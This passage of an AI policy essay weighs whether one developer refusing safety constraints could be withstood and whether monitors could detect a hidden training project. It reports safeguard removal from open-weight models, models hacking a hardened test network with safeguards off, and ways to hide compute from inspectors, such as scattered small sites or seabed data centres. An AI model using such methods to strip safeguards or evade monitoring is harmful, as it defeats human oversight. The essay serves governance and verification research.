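Companies kept releasing models while a rival held back. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. In November, while Anthropic was delaying its next pretraining run, OpenAI released its 6.2 models and Google released Gemini Neon. Anthropic also released new models during the delay, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

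None of this shows that anyone sped up because a rival had stopped. Models take months to prepare, so work on these releases probably began before the pauses. The best evidence that a developer loses its position by being cautious is Amodei's statement about Mythos, but he has an interest in making Anthropic's sacrifice look large. Pauses of 11 days or two weeks are also too short to show how rivals would respond to a developer that fell six months behind.

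### No replacement for agents

No frontier developer had publicly replaced its agents with a safe-by-design system by early December 2026. OpenAI made its agents more autonomous and added safeguards around them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for Astra describes changes to pretraining data and to how answers were graded in reinforcement learning, so some of the safety work took place at the design stage. Astra still depends on refusals, filters and monitoring, however, and the AI policy publication Transformer reported that it was much harder to monitor than earlier models.

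In 2026, developers willing to accept safety constraints delayed releases by between 11 days and about four months, used extra computing, and cancelled one release. None of them gave up selling agents, and OpenAI was adding new ones during its September pause. This does not count as a refusal to adopt a safe design, because neither LawZero's nor Russell's was ready. Premise 2 therefore remains untested for the sacrifice that matters most, which is giving up agent sales.

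## How much harm one refusing developer could do

The companies in the previous section all accepted some delay or expense for safety. Premise 3 is that if a developer accepts neither, the rest of the world could withstand whatever it builds. Russell's Dr. Evil is a poor example of such a developer, because few people who would reject a safe design want to take over the world.

### Why a developer might refuse

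Some developers don't believe in the danger, and they may be sincere and well informed. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes a similar mistake in the 1954 Castle Bravo thermonuclear test. American scientists predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of its lithium isotopes would not contribute to the reaction. A laboratory that made such a mistake about its AI would see no reason to pay for a safe design. Evidence could change its mind, but could not change the minds of most other developers that reject safety constraints.

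Others object to control on principle. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery, and a government bans physics research to keep the method secret. Somebody who opposes the ban then publishes the method, perhaps to show that the ban doesn't work. The AI equivalent would be an engineer who publishes a powerful model's weights without safeguards, even if the safeguards cost nothing, because he thinks no company or government should decide what people may do with AI.

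States may refuse for military advantage. The Manhattan Project began partly out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first, and many of its scientists carried on after Germany's defeat. Bostrom asks what its leaders would have done if they had calculated a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten years to settle the question. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler wouldn't wait. More recently, Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese actors used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country in August. These reports concern the use of AI, not its design, and don't show that anyone turned down a safe design. Booz Allen is also a defence contractor with an interest in such threats.

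Criminals want money and need a working economy to spend it in, so a ransomware gang wouldn't want a catastrophe. But it would use an unconstrained agent to break into more companies, and it would have little reason to pay for precautions against a catastrophe.

Finally, a few people want destruction itself. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual", meaning those who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He cites Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995. Both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks both would probably have used them.

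Among these refusers, states and large companies can pay for a frontier training run. Gangs, cults and lone idealists mostly can't, so they depend on weights that others have published or that they can steal.

### Many small chances

Let p be the chance that one refusing developer causes a catastrophe in some period, and n the number of such developers. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

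1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

With p at 2 per cent, five developers create a risk of about 10 per cent and fifty create a risk of about 64 per cent. For fifty developers to create a risk of only 10 per cent, p would have to fall to about 0.2 per cent.

Real developers are not independent, and assuming that they are can make the estimated risk too high or too low. Suppose fifty groups rely on the same published model. There is a 10 per cent chance that the model is good enough for what they want. If it is, each group has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding, and if it isn't, they all fail. Each group's overall chance is still 2 per cent, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now only about 10 per cent. In this example, making the model less useful for harm would reduce the risk much more than catching half the groups.

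Imitation has the opposite effect. Bostrom expects that one spectacular attack would give other people the idea, so p would rise for everyone else. Defenders who survived the first attack would also learn from it.

How many successes it takes to endanger the world depends on the harm each one does. Bostrom contrasts two cases, each requiring a year's work by a semi-skilled team of five. If the team makes one bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If it makes a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. He considers it an open question whether any technology will be that dangerous, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that none will.

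### The most optimistic judge

A developer with good intentions can still release a harmful system. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can take an action that affects the whole group. If each relies on their own judgment, someone will act more often than is good for the group. The person who acts is usually the one who most underestimates the harm, and the others' caution doesn't stop them.

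For example, suppose that publishing a certain model would do 1 unit of harm on balance. Each laboratory estimates the effect with a normally distributed error (standard deviation 1) and publishes if it expects a benefit. A single laboratory would publish by mistake 16 per cent of the time. If five laboratories make independent estimates, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one publishes, and with fifty laboratories publication is almost certain.

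*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the unilateralist's curse with the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding lower. A laboratory could likewise treat its rivals' restraint as evidence that it had missed a danger. The curse is weaker for actors who learn from others' behaviour in this way, as the LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* discusses. But the correction works only if the laboratory respects its rivals' judgment. A laboratory that considers them timid, or thinks they are protecting their profits, will learn nothing from their restraint.

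*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people acting alone have not done more harm than good, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't support their principle of going along with the group. This is a fair objection to the principle as a general rule. It is weaker for publishing the weights of a dangerous model, because no one can take them back and because past cases give little guidance about mistakes that would end human history.

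### How fast the number grows

If only organisations that can train a frontier model counted, n would be small. It grows when someone publishes the weights of a similarly capable model, and as developers learn to reach a given capability with less computing power.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had put the lag at around three months.

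*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best open model AISI tested, the Chinese GLM-5.2, did as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, which require long chains of steps, it matched a closed model that was nearly seven months older. A run against one of these networks cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the closed model.

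It isn't clear that the gap is still closing. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for Epoch in October, reached the estimate in its title by comparing GLM-5.2's successor with closed models. Barry used a different measure from AISI's, so the two figures don't show that the gap widened over the summer. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, considered GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The general figures may also be too low. *How far behind are open models*, another LessWrong post, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. If Epoch's index has the same bias, the general lag is closer to eight months than four.

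OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open models stay six or seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, anyone will be able to download a model that hacks about as well in March or April 2027. This is an extrapolation, and AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open developers will match the large jumps that closed models have made since April 2026.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. By then, n is the number of people who would misuse such a model and have the patience to get it working, rather than the number of developers. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a June 2026 warning from the Five Eyes intelligence allies as an admission that governments can no longer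 restrict powerful hacking AI to people who mean well.

### Safeguards in published weights

Publishing a model's weights leaves only the safeguards that the developer trained into the model. Several groups have tested whether those can survive tampering.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra protection against tampering. For every model, they found at least one way to make it comply with harmful requests while keeping most of its ability. They note that people who invent protective methods often report much greater resistance to tampering than outside testers later find.

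Training a model to refuse leaves its dangerous knowledge in place. To keep it out from the start, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed documents related to biological threats from the training data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the total computation, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models still lacked most of the knowledge after up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could resist.

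Retraining on 300 million tokens is still modest, at about a twentieth of 1 per cent of the 550 billion used in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues say that someone who could retrain a model for 100 steps could probably continue for thousands more at little extra cost. They think good data might be harder to get than computing power. Their filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question. None of the defences they tried withstood a combination of attacks.

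Later work suggests that the method can improve. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and word fragments about medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, instead of whole documents. This worked better on larger models. Their largest models learned only as much medicine as an unfiltered model would have learned with one seven-thousandth of the training computation. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by suppressing medical knowledge during training. Their 1-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as much retraining to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone.

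Filtering also requires someone to identify the dangerous text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98 per cent of it, but more than half of what the filter flagged was harmless. The paper's own method tolerates more labelling mistakes than filtering. It confines the unwanted knowledge to certain parameters, which the developer deletes after training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls it an open question whether the results for text carry over to models that learn from biological sequences.

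These experiments used models far smaller than those at the frontier, and they dealt with specialised facts that a model can lack and still be useful. Hacking mostly requires skill at programming and at working through long problems, which is what customers pay for, so filtering would probably do much less against an unconstrained agent that attacks computers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering doesn't remove bad tendencies either, because a model can behave badly without precise knowledge. Filtering also relies on the developer that publishes the weights, and an engineer who objects to control on principle will skip it.

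### Attack and defence in software

If many people will eventually have an unconstrained system, premise 3 depends on how well safe systems could withstand it. AISI published the most relevant test on 1 December 2026.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI told the models only that they had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI spent five months building and securing the network, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports, and the models broke it the first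 time anyone used it.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result shows roughly what an unconstrained system of this ability could do. It shows less about what such a system could do against opposition, because no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. The network was also small, one standard protection was off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it observed.

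The low price also helps defenders. A network's owner could pay a few hundred dollars to have a safe system attack it, then fix the flaws it found, months before anyone could download an equally good model. The main argument for defence is that willing developers have this lead, and that they and their customers have far more computing power than a gang or a cult. They could use it to search the world's software for flaws and to watch networks continuously for intruders.

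Garfinkel and Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that as both sides invest more, the advantage may go first to the attacker and later to the defender. In a simple version of their argument, a program has 100 flaws, the attacker and defender each have the same chance x of finding any given flaw, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, an average of 100x(1 − x).

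| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | almost 100% |
| 50% | 25 | almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | almost 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

As AI improves for both attackers and defenders, things get worse until each side finds half the flaws, and then get better. But if an attacker needs only one flaw, the defender benefits little until it has found nearly all of them. Whether one flaw is enough depends on the target's other defenses. A bank with several layers of protection and good backups can survive a break-in, so an attacker has to exploit a series of flaws without being noticed.

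The example also assumes that a flaw disappears as soon as the defender finds it, but the fix still has to reach every user. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. Firefox's developers had published the corrected code before they shipped each update, and that code revealed where the flaw was. A model months behind the frontier can therefore exploit a flaw that it might never have found itself.

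Defences also spread unevenly. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack* says only a few hundred approved organisations have access to the American models that are best at hacking, and whoever approves them cannot know who will be attacked next. It recommends that everyone else build their defences on open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In the same article, Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

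Open weights increase both n and the number of capable defenders. Attackers probably gain more at first, since they need only one victim who hasn't yet updated.

### The lead that defence needs

For software, defenders need a lead longer than the time it takes to find a flaw, write a fix and get it installed nearly everywhere. AI can shorten the first two stages to days. Installation depends on people, and a hospital that updates its systems twice a year may take six months, longer than the low end of AISI's range for the lag. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours and disconnect old systems they can't update. If most did, a lead of a few months would be ample. The Firefox result shows that users must also receive a fix before attackers can study it, which no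 lead over other models can ensure.

In the 2023 essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio proposed a more organised defence. He wants a network of independent, non-profit laboratories under multilateral oversight, which would develop safe AI and use it to prepare defences against rogue systems. He prefers several laboratories to one so that no single failure or seizure of power would leave the world undefended. The laboratories would need systems at least as capable as any unconstrained one, and a long enough lead to design countermeasures and persuade governments to adopt them. They would also have to maintain that lead with each new generation of models. Each laboratory would hold model weights worth stealing, so having more laboratories would also increase the risk of theft.

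Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposes speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, an approach he calls defensive acceleration, or "d/acc". His examples in *My techno-optimism* (2023) include secure software, vaccines and cleaner indoor air. Such measures would help against every kind of refuser without anyone having to identify the refusers first. But refitting ventilation in millions of buildings would take years, much longer than any lead that willing developers now have. Buterin seems to recognise this problem. In a January 2025 sequel, he considered giving governments the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years to gain time to prepare.

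Biology is the hardest case for premise 3, because human bodies can't be patched like software. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and took much longer to reach most of the world. If a single release could kill billions, a defence that arrived after the attack would be too late for many of them, however good the AI that designed it. Bostrom therefore favours controlling the steps that must happen in the physical world, for example by having a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA. Such controls protect people even from a model with unlimited knowledge, provided that it can't get round them. In his view, the world would remain permanently vulnerable without any protective technology, and no lead would be long enough.

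The lag of open-weight models doesn't apply to a state that trains its own. Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is already short, and a state might save time by skipping safety constraints. If it drew ahead, the safe systems would be defending against a more capable system, and the state could choose its targets with care. Premise 3 is therefore most plausible for criminals who attack well-run networks with models several months old, and least plausible for a state at the frontier or a cult that needs only one biological attack to succeed. For the state or the cult, the argument has to rely on others finding and stopping the project.

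## Whether a hidden AI project could be found

If a developer that refuses safety constraints works in secret, others have to find its project before they can stop it. Premise 4 is that monitors would find it. The hardest case is a government that signs an agreement to build only safe AI and then breaks it, because a government can pay for a frontier training run and controls what inspectors may see on its territory.

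### The traces of a large project

A frontier training run needs chips, electricity, cooling, staff and money, and each leaves a trace.

Chips leave sales records because very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU*, a July study for the Existential Risk Observatory, that nobody could yet build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. A hidden project therefore has to get its chips from the same few suppliers as everyone else.

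Electricity use is harder to interpret, because a monitor can infer from a steady load that something large is running, but not what it is. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) day and night, which its power company would notice. But smelters, paper mills and large hospitals also draw power around the clock, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which use as much as 500 MW.

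Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so a data centre needs a lot of cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its map of AI data centres lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories in satellite images: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Epoch estimates power capacity from the type, size and number of the cooling units. It thinks four-fifths of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

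Epoch also estimates the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. A 10 MW site would cost about $380 million and a 100 MW site about $3.8 billion. A large state could afford this, but its suppliers and banks would have records of the spending.

A typical search combines several of these traces. Epoch heard about Amazon data centres in Mississippi from the New York Times. After reading that some were in Madison County, it searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of newly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site it already knew in Indiana. Local permits often supply the address, the number of generators and the owner. But Amazon wasn't hiding its data centres, and a government with a secret project would not publish its permits.

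### Counting chips and locating them

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the monitors' work into three tasks: keeping known chips from being misused (covered in the next section), making sure that every new chip goes to a monitored facility, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They conclude that the search for undeclared chips would fail first as dangerous projects became smaller, because it is the only task that involves chips the monitors don't already know about.

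Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch, which estimated that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to Chinese customers as a group and 3.4 million to other owners, some known and some not. Koopmanschap and Barten think that monitors could trace many of these chips too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

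These "chips" appear to be H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's computing capacity at about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Many newer chips each match several H100s, so inspectors would have to find fewer physical chips than the number of H100-equivalents.

A monitor can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified the facilities that house about 15 per cent of the chip stock. This figure seems to date from November 2025, when Epoch's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presented 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. Epoch has since searched much more widely, and estimates that its map covered 46 per cent of the world's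 AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

Epoch, a small research organisation, therefore roughly tripled its coverage in a year, mostly from public sources, so the 15 per cent figure did not show the limit of what determined monitors could find. Most of the missing capacity is probably not hidden, because Epoch concentrates on the United States and on large sites. It acknowledges that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. But it has not tested its methods against an owner who was trying to hide a data centre.

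Inspectors with legal powers could demand sales and delivery records that Epoch never sees. They would need those records because a small error in a large count can conceal a large project. If inspectors accounted for 99 per cent of 20.2 million chips, the missing 1 per cent would be about 200,000, enough for two sites of 100,000 or twenty sites of 10,000. Outsiders' estimates are far less accurate. Epoch's confidence interval for Google's own chips alone runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

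A government can try to control chips and still lose track of enough for a large cluster. Epoch cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that over 100,000 of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 despite American export controls, although the true number is very uncertain. Epoch leaves these chips out of its Chinese total. Nobody has shown that they are all in one place or belong to one developer.

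Even so, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends relying on tracking chips more than on searching for secret buildings. Fewer than 20 factories matter for the supply of AI chips, but there are thousands of data centres, and most of the power they use is unrelated to AI. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would have to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began. The chips they missed would gradually wear out and fall behind newer chips. But until tracking begins, each month's sales add to the stock that inspectors would later have to find.

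### How small a site monitors can find

Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitors, mainly using satellites, to find most sites that nobody is deliberately hiding, down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW. Cooling sets this limit, because cooling towers and large water-cooled plants make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, and American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres rarely have cooling towers, so a small building with an array of them stands out.

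A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only the kind of cooling found on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The number of places to check also increases quickly as the size threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 study that estimated there were 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and inspectors could plausibly visit each one. The same study put the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000.

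The direct evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes from one small open project, a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, so the program was not tested on sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one analysis can show that detection is possible at 10 MW but cannot rule it out at 5 MW. Intelligence agencies may already be able to detect smaller data centres than this program can.

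Monitors could also do worse. Epoch has found that some data centres with tens of thousands of chips lack the usual outward signs, although it expects such buildings to become less practical as chips run hotter. Searching a whole country also produces false alarms. In a made-up example, if a program examined a million large buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have to rule out a thousand buildings before they could be confident they had found the hidden project.

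A larger site could go undetected if its developer deliberately concealed it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors could not then rule out a hidden site of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal, but warn that the whole range is very uncertain because hardly anyone has studied the question. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page lists one known site in Nebraska at 199,000 H100-equivalents, about twice the top of that range.

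*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, September 2026) assesses whether a state could carry out a training run with 100,000 H100-equivalents in a data centre on the seabed. It finds that power and cooling would be manageable and that repairs would be the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians fix many faults by hand, for example by cleaning or reconnecting a cable, but in existing underwater designs nobody can reach the machines until a ship lifts them out.

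Teague and colleagues conclude that only a well-resourced state could hide an AI project on the seabed. Doing so would take a lot of money and time, and would make sense only for a state that valued secrecy above everything else. Satellites would probably not detect the finished site, so monitors would have the best chance of finding it while ships were building or servicing it. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and fewer can lay the heavy power cables such a site needs. Building the hulls takes similar skills to building full-size submarines, which between 14 and 17 countries can do. Monitors can watch those ships and shipyards. Teague and colleagues think a state would find it much easier to hide a project on land, so the seabed adds little to the danger.

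### What a hidden site could train

A hidden site of 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, 10²⁵ in about a month and 10²⁷ in about eight years. These times assume that each chip runs at 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, for a total of 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. Epoch believes that most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process twice as fast, so the times could be half as long.

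Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four of them, all from 2025, specify compute thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues, would ban comparatively small training runs. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, would ban only much larger runs.

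| Proposal | Training run it would ban | Time needed by 10,000 H100s | Time needed by 100,000 H100s | Point at which licensing or monitoring would begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours | 10²² FLOP, or 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 month | 3 days | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years | 10 months | 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 100 H100s |
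| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years | 10 months | 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 1,000 H100s |

Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre express their limits on capacity in FLOP per second, and the table converts them at the H100's peak speed.

If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, the chips at a hidden site near the smallest size satellites can detect would become obsolete before the site exceeded it. A site with 100,000 chips could exceed it in less than a year. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, a site that satellites might well miss could exceed it in three or four days. A lower limit is therefore much harder to enforce, but it leaves a wider safety margin if dangerous capabilities turn out to need less computation than expected.

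The thresholds in the last column are far below what satellites can detect, so rules set at a level like 16 H100s depend almost entirely on tracking each chip from the factory.

Retraining an existing model takes even less compute. Scher and colleagues would ban any later training that used more than 10²³ FLOP, which 100 H100s could perform in a month. A criminal gang that retrains published weights to remove their safeguards can stay well below this limit. Monitoring data centres would be almost useless against such a gang, and the world would have to rely on its defences, on ordinary police work or on keeping dangerous weights from being published. Premise 4 is therefore plausible only for developers who reject safety constraints and need a large training run of their own.

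### Better algorithms and scattered training

The computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls as researchers find better algorithms. Scher and Thiergart use a 2024 estimate that efficiency improves about threefold a year. The estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who found that the computation needed for a given performance in language modelling halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

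Suppose a dangerous capability takes 100,000 H100s today, a number that monitors would probably notice. If the requirement halves every 8 months, 10,000 H100s will be enough in just over two years, or between about one and a half and nearly four years across the interval around that estimate. Monitors would then have to find a site at the limit of what satellites can detect, even though the agreement and the danger haven't changed.

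*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives some reason to expect a slower decline in the computing power needed for training. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the improvement between 2012 and 2023 came from methods that help large training runs far more than small ones. Efficiency at the frontier improved by a factor of about 7,000, or 2.2 times a year. Gains that did not depend on scale were less than a factor of 100, or about 1.5 times a year. If a hidden project got only those gains, a tenfold reduction would take more than five years. These estimates cover only the first stage of training and may miss progress in the later stages, which now account for much of a model's skill. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) name algorithmic progress as one of the trends that will determine how long monitoring remains viable, but do not estimate its speed.

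Better algorithms also help developers who work in the open. Scher and Thiergart point out that those with the most chips may therefore keep the most capable systems, so monitors concerned only with the frontier could still focus on the largest sites. This is reassuring as long as willing developers keep advancing and use their systems for defence. It is much less reassuring if an agreement stops them from advancing, because a hidden project could then overtake them.

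Newer chips also make computing capacity easier to hide, because they provide more of it per megawatt. Epoch projects that Google's Omaha site will grow from 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of power to 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028. With the same capacity per megawatt, a 10 MW site would hold about 8,400 H100-equivalents at the start of that growth and about 23,000 in 2028. If satellites still miss sites below 10 MW in 2028, an undetected site could hold nearly three times as much computing capacity.

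A developer may not need one large site. The chips in a training run have to exchange updates constantly, so developers have usually kept them close together. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) discusses a Google DeepMind method that lets distant groups of chips train a model of similar quality while exchanging about 100 times less data, for models with billions of parameters. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects such training to become common even though it will complicate policies meant to control AI. The DeepMind researchers listed the method's behavior at larger sizes as a question for later work.

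Scher and Thiergart describe how a training run that needs 100,000 H100s could be split across 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Each data centre would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and would be too small for Clymer's program to find. They suppose, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that splitting the run might raise its cost by 30 per cent, which a state could afford. Nobody has publicly trained a frontier model across 20 distant sites of this size.

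Scattering a project also gives monitors more chances to discover it. If each of 20 sites had an independent 10 per cent chance of discovery, monitors would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one, and the first site might lead them to the others. If the chance per site were 2 per cent, that would fall to 33 per cent. Scattering therefore helps the refusing developer only if small sites are much harder to find than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis suggests that this is true when monitors rely on satellites. When monitors rely on records of chips or on informants, the total number of chips and people matters more than the number of buildings they occupy.

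### People and the Soviet biological weapons programme

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to check compliance by projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Three of them rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. None of these three needs new technology, so governments could start using them immediately, but Baker and colleagues describe their effectiveness as unclear. Whistleblower programmes depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on whether the accomplices can lie without being caught. Baker and colleagues count satellite images only as a supplement.

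The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a state can keep a large number of people quiet. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially did civilian research. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later said that about 60,000 people worked on the programme at its peak, roughly half of them in Biopreparat.

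By the mid-1970s, satellite photographs had led American analysts to think that some Soviet plants might make biological weapons, but the photographs could not show what went on inside. In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States said publicly in 1980 that it suspected an accident at a military laboratory, and Western scientists argued about the cause for years. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992 he led a team to the city, and the team's results, published in 1994, showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound on a single day.

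The decisive information came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992. That year Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the violations. This was 17 years after the convention came into force and 13 years after the outbreak, but less than 3 years after Pasechnik defected.

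If Biopreparat employed an average of 30,000 people for the 15 years before Pasechnik became its first senior scientist to defect, its staff had worked about 450,000 person-years by then. At the same rate, a secret AI project with 1,000 staff would have less than a 0.5% chance of losing a senior scientist to defection in two years. This calculation is crude because it relies on a single defection. The Soviet Union was also unusually good at stopping its citizens from leaving or talking to foreigners, whereas AI engineers travel, publish and have friends at rival companies. In addition, most Biopreparat staff knew only their own part of the work. Still, the calculation suggests that monitors should not count on an informant from a small project in a closed country.

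In some ways, a hidden AI project would be easier to find than a secret biological weapons program. The convention had no inspectors or other system for verifying compliance, so detecting the Soviet program depended on intelligence agencies and on individuals willing to come forward. An agreement on AI could include inspections, rewards and protection for whistleblowers, and a registry of chips. A frontier training run depends on chips from a handful of factories, so a missing shipment of 10,000 chips would give inspectors a lead. Inspectors of biological laboratories have no comparable lead, because anthrax can be grown from a small sample in equipment that also makes vaccines.

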